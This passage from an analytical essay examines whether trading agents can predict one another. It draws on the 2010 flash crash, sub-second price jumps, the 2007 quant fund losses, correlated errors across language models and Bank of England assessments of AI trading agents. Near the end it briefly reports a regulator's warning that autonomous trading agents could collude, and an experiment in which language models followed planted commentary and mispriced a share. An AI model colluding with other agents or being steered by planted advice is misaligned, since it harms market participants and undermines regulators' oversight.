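But the high-frequency traders seem to have made money on 6 May, whereas traders who are badly surprised usually lose it. In the 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated each group's profits by multiplying its holdings before each trade in the market by the price change from that trade, then adding up the results. The high-frequency traders made a profit on all four days and appear to have been "even more successful" on 6 May. The slower middlemen seem to have lost significant amounts during the crash. These estimates cover only the E-mini, leave out trading fees and treat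 the 16 high-frequency accounts as one group, so individual firms could have lost heavily.

The high-frequency traders could do this without foreseeing the crash because they held few contracts and held them briefly. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and if prices stayed the same, they would typically sell half their holdings within about 140 seconds. The quantitative funds that lost money together in August 2007 held their positions for much longer.

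High-frequency traders could predict the price one second ahead slightly better than chance. In the three days before the crash, when they bought more than they sold in one second, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick in the next. That is only about $2 per contract, but these 16 accounts traded more than 1.4 million contracts on 6 May. A trader who can make such predictions all day has little need to know where the price will be in 13 minutes.

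Even the hot-potato trades may have been deliberate. Middlemen often "scratch" a trade, reselling a contract at the price they paid, as soon as they suspect that the market is turning against them. The 2014 draft reports that scratches completed within the same second, with the trader's next trade, made up 2.8% of high-frequency traders' trades on the earlier days and 4.3% on 6 May. A trader would behave this way if it didn't know what its peers would do next and had arranged its business so that not knowing didn't matter much.

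#### Leaving before the worst

Another possibility is that the fast traders expected trouble and withdrew from the market. High-frequency traders' sales of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with some of the steepest price falls. According to the official report, many firms had also set their systems to stop trading after an unusually large price move, so that staff could check what was happening.

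Neither behavior required much foresight. The high-frequency traders' ordinary pattern would lead them to sell into a falling market, and a system that stops after a large price move only has to detect the move. A trader that had predicted the whole crash would have had an even better reason to stop buying early, because a buyer at 2:40 was about to lose money. Its departure would have left fewer buyers for everyone else. Better forecasts could therefore have made the crash happen sooner instead of preventing it, unless some traders had also expected the recovery and had enough money to wait for it.

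This matters for relative improvement because a trader can cope with a crash by withdrawing from the market, which does not reduce the number of crashes.

#### A large order in a thin market

The size of the sale may explain most of the fall. During the 13 minutes, investors who were building up or running down large positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than about 6,000. Opportunistic traders took most of the rest, probably because many of them could limit their risk by selling shares at the same time.

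Kirilenko and colleagues relate this to a theory that Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang published in 2008. Standing ready to buy at all times costs money, so middlemen keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances. When an unusually large one arrives, the price has to fall far enough to pay them, or somebody else, for taking the extra risk. A crash can therefore happen without bad news, even if everyone understands the situation. In their 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues write that, by this account, the high-frequency traders could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without drastically changing their strategies.

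The size of the sale can't be the whole explanation, because the same company had previously sold as much over five hours. This sale was faster, and the program set its speed by the volume of trading. As the other programs traded contracts among themselves more quickly, volume rose, and its rule called for faster selling. The program was responding to the group's behaviour without any model of what had caused it. This is the clearest failure of anticipation in the episode, but it was made by a slow investor's crude program, not by the high-frequency traders.

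#### Manipulation and market structure

In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the E-mini market. The CFTC alleged that for more than two hours before the steepest part of the fall, Sarao used a program to keep large sell orders on display. The program moved the orders whenever the price came near, so nobody was likely to trade against them. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, the offence of posting orders one intends to cancel.

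Spoofing misleads traders who study posted orders to predict what others will do. If it contributed to the crash, so did the programs' attempts to anticipate one another. But Sarao had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed, so his spoofing could have been at most one cause among several.

Kirilenko and colleagues cite other research on how the markets were connected. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that the usual link between the price of the E-mini and the price of the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash, so buyers in one market could no longer easily absorb selling in the other. Ananth Madhavan found that the funds that fell to extremely low prices tended to be ones whose trading was spread across many exchanges. Neither explanation depends on how well any program could predict its peers.

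David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara measured how one-sided trading was and found abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. A trader watching this measure might have known that the market was fragile, but not that it would crash at 2:45.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a large, badly designed order met a thin market and ordinary trading rules made the fall worse. The high-frequency traders might have been unable to foresee the crash, as one would expect under persistent shortfall. But the records contain trades, not forecasts, so nobody can tell from them what the programs predicted.

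### Jumps that last less than a second

The 2010 crash took minutes, long enough for people to join in. Much faster price jumps in individual stocks are also common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) found 18,520 of them in price records from several exchanges for 2006 to 2011.

To count as a crash, a stock's price had to tick down at least ten times before ticking up and fall by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. An upward spike had to meet the same conditions in reverse. The paper shows one crash and one spike in detail, and each took 25 milliseconds. Across all the stocks, there were on average 12 to 15 jumps per trading day, with crashes and spikes about equally common. Shorter jumps were far more frequent, with roughly ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000.

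Johnson and colleagues infer that people and programs together set prices on longer timescales, while programs alone set them when events become too fast for people. The sizes of price jumps lasting more than a second closely followed a power law, a pattern in which larger events are rarer by a fixed proportion. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that the king is in checkmate.

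#### A minority game for trading programs

Their explanation uses a relative of the minority game. The agents respond to the last m price movements, and an agent can sit out a round if none of its strategies has done well enough. Many possible strategies hardly differ, so the model treats only 2ᵐ⁺¹ of them as distinct. Its behaviour depends on the ratio

2ᵐ⁺¹ / N = (number of distinct strategies) / (number of agents).

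As in the original game, agents crowd into the same strategies when the ratio is low. Below 1, many of them buy or sell together, and above 1, large price changes are rare. A ratio of 1 corresponds to 2ᵐ / N = 0.5, close to where Savit and colleagues found the smallest swings.

Suppose 1,000 agents have two strategies each and look at the last three price movements. There are only 16 distinct strategies, or about one for every 62 agents. According to the model's formulas, the gap between the numbers of buyers and sellers has a standard deviation between 144 and 204. If each agent decided by tossing a coin, it would be about 32. Doubling the number of agents doubles the standard deviation in the model but increases it by only about 41% with coin tosses.

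The model can also produce a crash and a rebound without outside news. Suppose the strategies with the best records all involve selling after three falls in a row. After three falls, the agents sell and the price falls again. The last three movements are still falls, so the agents keep selling until those strategies lose their lead. If the agents also strongly tend to buy after three rises, the price can later climb back in the same way.

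Johnson and colleagues argue that in real markets, a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and can use little history, which makes m small and pushes the ratio below 1. If they are right, a market of fast programs is prone to sudden jumps because programs that must act so fast have few ways to differ. An upgrade that made every program faster but also simpler would make jumps more likely. One that let them consider more history in the same time might help, as longer memories did in the minority game.

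However, Johnson and colleagues assume the link between speed and simplicity and do not measure it. Their data don't identify who was trading, so they can't show that the agents in any particular jump were following the same strategy. They acknowledge that distinguishing their explanation from others may require data that identify the traders.

They also suggest that the jumps were connected to the 2008 financial crisis, because the ten stocks with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions. They compare the jumps to tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft's fuselage before it breaks. A simpler explanation may be that bank shares were exceptionally volatile in those years, and a volatile stock crosses a fixed threshold of 0.8% more often.

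#### One order can make a jump

Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon offer a rival explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They examined jumps from the most volatile months of the same period and traced many to a type of order that American rules allow.

A stock in the United States trades on many exchanges at once, and the rules generally forbid an exchange from carrying out a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader can avoid the delay this causes by using an "intermarket sweep order". The trader takes responsibility for sending orders to the other exchanges that display better prices, and the exchange that receives the sweep order can then fill it immediately, moving through its waiting orders at worse and worse prices.

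If there are few waiting orders, a single sweep can push the price down ten ticks within milliseconds. That would meet Johnson and colleagues' definition of a crash even if no program had reacted to another. The causes would be one trader's hurry to sell, the shortage of waiting orders, and rules that protect only the best price on each exchange.

Each explanation could be right about some of the jumps, so the 18,520 events can't be used as a count of failures in mutual prediction. They do show how often prices move too fast for anyone to intervene. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many accounts were trading during each jump and whether the later trades were responses to the earlier ones.

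### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

On 15 October 2014, the prices of American government bonds, known as Treasuries, shot up and came back down within 12 minutes. This was surprising because a large market with many buyers should be hard to disturb, and Treasuries are among the most heavily traded assets in the world. The market was worth $12.7 trillion in 2015, according to *Just Released* (2015), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

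At 8:30 that morning, the government had published retail sales figures that were slightly worse than expected. Yields, the returns that bonds offer investors, fell, which means bond prices rose. From 9:33 to 9:45, prices moved abruptly and then reversed. *Joint Staff Report*, the official slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, says this happened "despite the apparent absence of news". Over the whole day, the ten-year yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level.

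Five official bodies investigated, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two regulators that had examined the 2010 crash. They had non-public trading data from the bond market and the related futures market. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) found no "clear, single cause" (quoted in the law firm Proskauer's summary). The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the likely contributors as changes in investors' positions and their views of global risk, fewer waiting orders, and changes in the flow of orders and in who was willing to trade.

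This event fits persistent shortfall better than the 2010 crash does, because there was no $4 billion sale to blame. Investigators with months to work and access to confidential records could find no single cause, so a trading program that saw only public prices would have had little chance of predicting the event. But an event without a single cause may still have warning signs. A program could have noticed, for instance, that the waiting orders had thinned out, without knowing what would happen next.

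The inquiry also doesn't show that programs caused the price swing by reacting to one another. Two of the likely contributors, investors' positions and their views of global risk, came from decisions people had made over days or weeks. Programs may have turned those decisions into a 12-minute swing, but the official findings don't attribute the swing to them.

### Why a five-second pause can help

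The E-mini began to recover within seconds of the trading pause, which seems remarkable for such a short interruption. The trades of longer-term investors help explain the recovery. The table gives net figures from the 2014 draft, so an investor who bought 10 contracts and sold 4 counts as having bought 6.

| | Fall (13 minutes) | Recovery (23 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts sold by longer-term sellers | 84,000 | 110,000 |
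| Contracts bought by longer-term buyers | 50,000 | 110,000 |

When the price turned, selling slowed from about 6,400 contracts a minute to about 4,800, while buying rose from about 3,800 a minute to the same level. Plenty of investors therefore wanted E-minis at these prices, but too few had placed orders by 2:45. A pension fund that thinks shares are cheap may need minutes to decide to buy, and a slower program may need a few seconds to check that a price is real. High-frequency traders can sell thousands of contracts to one another before either has acted.

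During the pause, traders could post, change or cancel orders, but Globex carried out no trades, so new buy orders could accumulate without sellers immediately filling them. The exchange then matched the accumulated orders at a single price in an auction and returned to normal trading.

For a few seconds, a pause therefore removes the advantage of acting first. In continuous trading, a program that predicts a price fall has to sell before its rivals do, without waiting to see whether buyers will arrive. In an auction, an order that arrives two seconds later can trade at the same price as an earlier one. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that such pauses make traders coordinate their willingness to buy and sell instead of racing to trade first. They prefer pauses to a tax or a limit on high-frequency trading because they expect fast firms to pass those costs on to slower investors.

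The safeguard also only had to check whether the next trade would move the price by more than 6 points. It didn't have to detect the mutual fund's program, work out who was selling to whom or predict how far the price would drop. A system that can't predict how its members will interact can still limit the damage they do if someone can specify in advance what an abnormal result looks like.

The timing is strong evidence that the pause ended the fall, but it comes from a single case. The price had already dropped far enough to attract buyers and might have recovered without the pause. Individual stocks are a rough comparison, since they had no such pause and many went on to trade at absurd prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. But they also started with far fewer waiting orders, so the lack of a pause may not explain all of the difference.

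In June 2010, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for large American stocks whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Pauses are harder to arrange for stocks than for the E-mini, because trading can continue elsewhere unless all the exchanges stop together. Kirilenko and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that different regulators oversee the different markets and may have conflicting aims.

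Traders may also anticipate a pause, which gives those who want to sell a reason to do so before the market falls far enough to trigger it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed them for the day after a 7% move. The rule closed the markets early on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers blamed the closures on a rush to sell before the limit. The E-mini's safeguard gave traders much less reason to rush, because it lasted five seconds and depended on how far the next trade would move the price, not on how far the market had fallen that day.

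How well the remedy works also depends on who can enter the market during the pause. In 2010, the pause gave time to investors who were slower than the high-frequency traders but had their own view of what American companies were worth. If every participant were equally fast and relied on the same recent prices, a five-second pause would bring in nobody with better information. The auction would still remove the race to sell first, but it might reopen the market at a price no better than the last one.

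## Agents built alike that act alike

A group can be easy to predict even when its members are not. A car insurer can't tell which customers will have an accident this year, but it knows roughly how many will, because one driver's accident usually has little to do with another's. The estimate fails if an ice storm makes thousands of drivers crash on the same morning. Similarly, how well an agent can predict what its peers will jointly do depends largely on the correlation between them, the degree to which their choices or errors move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

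### When errors cancel out

Suppose an agent forecasts how much each of its N peers will buy or sell. Each forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors for any two peers have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the total error is the sum of the N variances, each σ², and the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each ρσ². This comes to

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The square root gives the typical error in the forecast of the total. For σ = 1, it is:

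| Correlation | 100 peers | 10,000 peers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,005 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 3,164 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the agents' errors are independent, a crowd 100 times as large has a total error only 10 times as large, so the forecast error shrinks relative to the size of the crowd. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the total error grows almost in proportion to the crowd. Few people would notice a correlation that weak between two agents, but it makes the total error for a group of 100 more than three times what it would be with independent errors.

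The 1,000 coin-tossing commuters in the earlier traffic example typically missed an even split by about 16 cars. If their tosses had a correlation of 0.1, they would typically miss by about 159. With that many extra cars on the back road, the trip would take 36 minutes by the back road and 27 by the highway.

Independence favours relative improvement, and the theory of mean-field games provides a formal version of the argument. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions in France, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in Canada, developed the theory in the mid-2000s. In these games, each agent is too small to matter alone and responds only to the overall distribution of what the others do. A mathematician solves such a game by guessing how the crowd will behave over time, working out a typical agent's best response, and checking that the guess is correct if everyone responds that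 way. When chance affects each agent independently, the effects nearly cancel out across a very large crowd, so an agent can forecast the crowd by analysing one typical peer instead of simulating all 99.

This still requires the agents to expect the same equilibrium. It also fails if a shock hits all the agents at once (common noise), because the crowd's behaviour is then random and the agents can plan only for its probabilities.

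The formula also shows how a general upgrade could fail to make the total easier to predict. Suppose better models halve σ, the typical error about each peer. If ρ stays the same, the error about the total halves too. But if the upgrade also makes 100 peers more alike, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.23, the error about the total stays about the same.

Correlation among an agent's peers is dangerous when it comes from a common cause the agent can't see, but harmless when the agent knows the cause. If all 100 peers will sell when a price reaches 90, and the agent knows this, it can predict their behaviour perfectly.

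### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Quantitative equity funds use computers to choose many shares to buy and many others to bet against. In August 2007, a group of these funds, run by highly skilled investors, lost large sums within a few days of one another, apparently because of a hidden common cause.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, the MIT economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind as the funds used, because the funds kept their holdings secret. Each day the strategy bought shares that had just lagged the market and bet against shares that had just beaten it. Without borrowing, it lost about 6.9% between 7 and 9 August, then gained about 5.9% on the 10th. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple its positions would have lost more than a quarter of its capital by the 9th.

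Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Some of those funds then reduced their positions to limit losses, which moved prices further.

Each fund knew what it held and could estimate how far its own sales would move prices, but it didn't know how many other funds held the same shares. Past prices were a poor guide because they came mostly from times when the other funds weren't all selling.

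The episode is a better example of persistent shortfall than the 2010 flash crash, since the likely victims were expert traders who misjudged other expert traders. But they lacked information that faster computers wouldn't have supplied. A regulator with a list of everyone's holdings could have used an ordinary spreadsheet to measure how much they overlapped. Khandani and Lo inferred the chain of sales from simulated returns, so their account remains a hypothesis.

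### How alike language models are

The funds of 2007 had arrived at similar strategies separately, but AI agents may share the model that makes their decisions. Researchers call this sharing algorithmic monoculture, and it can do harm even if the model is a good one. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that two employers can make worse hires overall when both adopt the same screening program, even if it is more accurate than their own separate judgments. After one employer has taken its favourite candidate, the other uses the same program to choose among the rest instead of judging them independently.

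Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company.

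In another simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

Some of the agreement between models may come from the test questions. A strong model gets the easy ones right, so a larger share of its errors should be on questions with a misleading option or a faulty answer key. Two strong models could then make the same mistakes without reasoning similarly in general.

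Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, directly measured how models' errors correlate. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and inferred each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one of their two methods, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

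This difference achieves little. N agents with correlation ρ average out as well as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ however large the group is. A group of 100 agents is equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.36, and about 3.7 at 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar result, in which a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided about two votes' worth of independent information.

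These experiments measure errors on questions with right answers, but whether agents form a crowd depends on what they do. Different models can still act alike. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) describes two funds that use different kinds of model but buy and sell the same shares, because they read the same prices and company filings and pursue similar goals. Copies of one model can act differently if their instructions, holdings or information differ.

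Competition gives agents some reason to differ. Kim and colleagues describe Raghavan's 2024 analysis of a game that rewards players for being both accurate and different from their rivals. A player may do better by using a less accurate model than its competitors or by adding randomness to its answers. But each firm has to guess which models its competitors have chosen.

### When the shared view is right, and when it is wrong

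Lo returned to the subject almost two decades after the 2007 losses as a co-author of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which tested how similarly language models trade. The researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied recent trends, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to that gap and compared what was left.

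Ross and colleagues found that averaging over even an unlimited number of models would leave about half the variance. If the remainders were independent, averaging over enough models would eliminate them. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, but whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference.

This is weak evidence against relative improvement. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Better models might also have smaller remainders. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the variance averaging can't remove is ρσ², which rises with capability only if ρ increases faster than σ² falls, but their regressions cover only the correlation, ρ.

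They also ran simulated markets in which language models traded alongside traders who placed random orders. The models knew roughly what the share was worth. As models replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The models' similarity was harmless here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

In another version, every model read eight pieces of commentary each round, all asserting that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

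The commentary contained advice to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow such advice. The example is still useful because a model in this market could have predicted its peers' trades perfectly by assuming they would do what it did. But it misjudged the share's value, and its peers' agreement would only have made it more confident in that judgment.

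Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, in which investors see what others have bought and may copy them. Language models relied more on their own information than people do, which offers some reassurance, but they could be made to herd when told to maximise profit. Agents can also act alike without copying each other. According to Institutional Investor, the National Bureau of Economic Research found that leading language models put an average of 41% of their model portfolios into semiconductor stocks. A model could make that choice without knowing what any other investor had done.

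### Shared models and shared selling rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI-run investment portfolios and, contrary to what one might expect, did not find that the market became more prone to crashes as more investors relied on the same model.

Each simulated client has an agent that forms views on 20 large American stocks, adjusts the client's portfolio, applies risk rules and trades. The views have a part that all AI providers share, a part specific to the provider, and a part specific to the client. If *h* is the client's part, *c* is the share of the rest that is common to all providers, and *H* is the chance that two clients use the same provider, the correlation between two clients' views is

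(1 − *h*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*).

Kohli assumed *h* = 0.4 and took *c* = 0.48 from the experiment by Ross and colleagues. He calculated *H* = 0.66 from worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. These values give a correlation of about 0.49, so even a very large number of clients is equivalent to only about two independent investors. Spreading the clients over a very large number of equal providers would raise that equivalent to only 3.5 investors.

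Yet concentration among providers did not make market-wide falls worse. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents with 5% of the market pushed it down by at least 1.4% through their own trades. Moving everyone from the actual mix of providers to ten providers with equal shares changed this figure by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%.

The shared views mostly moved money between stocks, because an agent that likes one company sells others to buy it. Clients whose agents have correlated views therefore crowd into the same shares, but their total investment changes little. The market-wide falls came from the risk rules, many of which took effect together when prices fell. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved a client's holdings after the client had lost 15%.

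Measures aimed at the rules therefore worked much better:

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Each sale spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' total trading when it surges | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
| Last three combined | −63% |

Concentration did matter when one provider made a mistake. Kohli gave one provider's agents false bad news for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

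Shared views seem so harmless partly because of how the simulation is designed. Each client has a fixed target for how much to hold in shares, and the agent's views normally move the portfolio only slightly away from it. The agents also follow rules and are not language models, as Kohli acknowledges, and no other traders anticipate their sales. A real agent might use the same language model to pick stocks and to decide when to get out of the market, in which case the model and the selling rule would no longer be separate causes.

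The distinction helps explain the funds' losses in August 2007. Similar holdings determined which shares lost money, and similar limits on losses made the funds sell them at the same time. If the limits had varied more, the funds might have lost less even with the same shares.

### Predicting a similar agent by consulting oneself

Similarity could also make peers easier to predict, since an agent can base its predictions on what it would do in their position, as Meulemans and colleagues' idealized agents do. Real peers have different instructions and information, so the agent would need to know how it would behave with theirs.

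Researchers disagree about how well language models can predict their own behaviour. In an experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a different model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

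*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to two small models and found no such advantage. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) covered twelve models from six companies and found that what models say about themselves is mostly generic, and that more capable models do no better. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict it better than a different model's explanations do, even when the different model is stronger.

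*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found models better at predicting models similar to themselves, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. This is weak evidence of introspection, but it suggests that similar agents can use their ability to predict themselves to predict each other. An agent can also predict a peer without describing itself, by working through the peer's situation as if it were its own, though this takes some computing time.

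Predicting that others will think as it does should help an agent that wants to match them. For example, two delivery robots meeting in a corridor can both keep right if each makes this prediction about the other. The prediction is much less useful when every agent wants to be in the minority.

Suppose 11 identical agents play the minority game, and each expects the others to choose as it does. No definite choice is consistent with that expectation, for the same reason that a shared forecast fails in the bar problem. Tossing a coin is consistent with it, but often produces fewer than the five winners the game allows.

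To do better, identical agents need something that tells them apart. If they were numbered from 1 to 11, the odd-numbered ones could choose A and the even-numbered ones B. The numbers would shift each round so that everyone took turns losing. No agent could gain in any round by switching alone, and agents that think alike might be more likely to settle on the same rule. But someone has to provide the numbers, and the agents must all know that the others are using them. The stronger models in Chong and colleagues' version of the game had private random numbers and still didn't regain their advantage.

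In a falling market, an agent that predicts what similar agents will do by asking what it would do itself could sell earlier, as better forecasts might have led traders to do in the 2010 flash crash. A fund in 2007 that expected similar funds to sell after losing 5% would have had a reason to sell before they did.

### The Bank of England's assessment

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risk of AI traders acting alike in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* He suggested that human traders' bounded rationality makes a market more resilient, because people with different limits make different decisions. If firms settle on the best way to build an AI trader, nobody will have much reason to fund alternatives. Hall expected this to raise correlation and amplify shocks, but thought AI traders might be as varied as people.

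He compared this future to the rise of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. Other firms imitated its methods in the 1990s, and the fund nearly collapsed in 1998. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. He named herding as a risk to watch.

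In April 2026 the Bank told the same committee that it would test whether AI agents might herd and amplify sell-offs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). In June it joined the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank in *Project Logos* (2026). The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less correlated.

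Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out its thinking later that month in *Agents of change* (2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in stressed markets. She wanted to know whether regulators could observe and contain what the agents do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

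Breeden also raised the idea of market-wide "kill switches", which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. They would resemble the circuit breakers that exchanges already use. The Bank is exploring whether markets need them but has not formally proposed them.

The Bank's warnings became more specific in November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and their interactions. It also warned that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected.

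The same report describes a recent case that resembles August 2007. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds. Information from market participants suggests that these funds added to a rise in French borrowing costs when they reduced their positions. The effects on other markets were limited, and the report does not attribute the episode to AI.

According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Committee thinks AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent works as intended. It also thinks their use in the most important financial functions has been limited so far. In a survey by the Bank and another British regulator, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

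These are a regulator's judgements about what might happen, and Project Logos may provide better evidence. The closest test of a kill switch so far is the trading limit in Kohli's simulation. When used alone, the limit took effect on 15% of days. When the agents also had varied risk settings and spread out their sales, the combined measures reduced the worst falls by more than the limit alone, and the limit took effect on fewer than 1% of days. A full kill switch would be riskier than a limit because it would also stop any agents that were buying.

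## Agents that anticipate or outpace their rivals

A trading firm that can react before a crowd does doesn't need to predict it. Some high-frequency traders have stayed ahead of close rivals for years. Programs that learn to trade and language models that bargain can also gain an advantage over other agents. These are the best evidence that agents can improve relative to their rivals, but the claim holds only if the gains survive when every agent gets the same upgrade.

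### What speed is worth

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) compares 16 high-frequency trading firms using confidential records from Sweden's financial regulator that identify who traded 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. The paper looks at cases where someone traded against one of a firm's waiting orders and the firm then traded against someone else's order in the same stock. It measures the firm's speed each month by the delay between the two trades, using roughly the fastest one in a thousand.

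The fastest firm's delay fell from about 62 microseconds (millionths of a second) in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Faster firms earned more, but once Baron and colleagues accounted for a firm's rank, its absolute speed had no statistically significant effect on revenue. These are their estimates after allowing for differences in how the firms traded:

| Rank by speed | Daily revenue (Swedish kronor) |
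|---|---|
| Below fifth | 10,900 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 |
| First | 51,000 |

Suppose three firms react in 50, 60 and 70 microseconds. If all three become ten times faster, they react in 5, 6 and 7 microseconds, and the same firm still reacts first.

The fastest firms earned more because they traded more; their profit per krona traded was not reliably higher. Baron and colleagues conclude that these firms reached more of the profitable opportunities in time but were no better than others at interpreting information.

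A firm might be both fast and profitable because it has better engineers, so the researchers also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections. Revenue grew more for the three firms that rose in the speed ranking than for the four that fell, which suggests that rank itself matters, though seven firms are too few to settle it.

The same firms tended to keep winning. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average the next month. Virtu, one of the firms in the sample, reported only one losing day in 1,238 trading days. New firms were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market.

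This shows that an agent can hold a lasting advantage over others that are almost as fast. But average revenue per firm showed no clear trend over the five years, even though the leading firms became several times faster. They traded more but earned less per krona traded, perhaps because they were competing for the same opportunities.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Suppose a share is on sale for £10.00 when a jump in the futures market makes it worth £10.05. Fast traders rush to buy it at the old price, while the seller rushes to cancel the order. Ordinary trading records show only who won, because the losers didn't trade.

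In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill used messages to the London Stock Exchange that include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race per minute in each major stock, most often lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth only about half a tick, but races made up about 20% of trading volume.

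Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all the wins and losses, with a majority of each, so the leading firms often lost to one another.

A firm in such a race can predict its rivals quite well, since it knows they will try to trade at the same out-of-date price. The prediction doesn't help much, because the firm's best response is still to trade at it before they do.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had studied a similar contest in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Firms raced to exploit brief gaps between the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the price of a New York fund that tracks the same index. As trading got faster, the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. Firms had to be faster to win, but the typical profit from exploiting a gap hardly changed.

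They proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then match them all at a single price. Suppose firm A learns of news 0.1 milliseconds before firm B. In continuous trading, A wins every time. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, A's head start matters only if the news arrives just before an auction, when A has time to submit an order and B doesn't. This happens about one time in 1,000.

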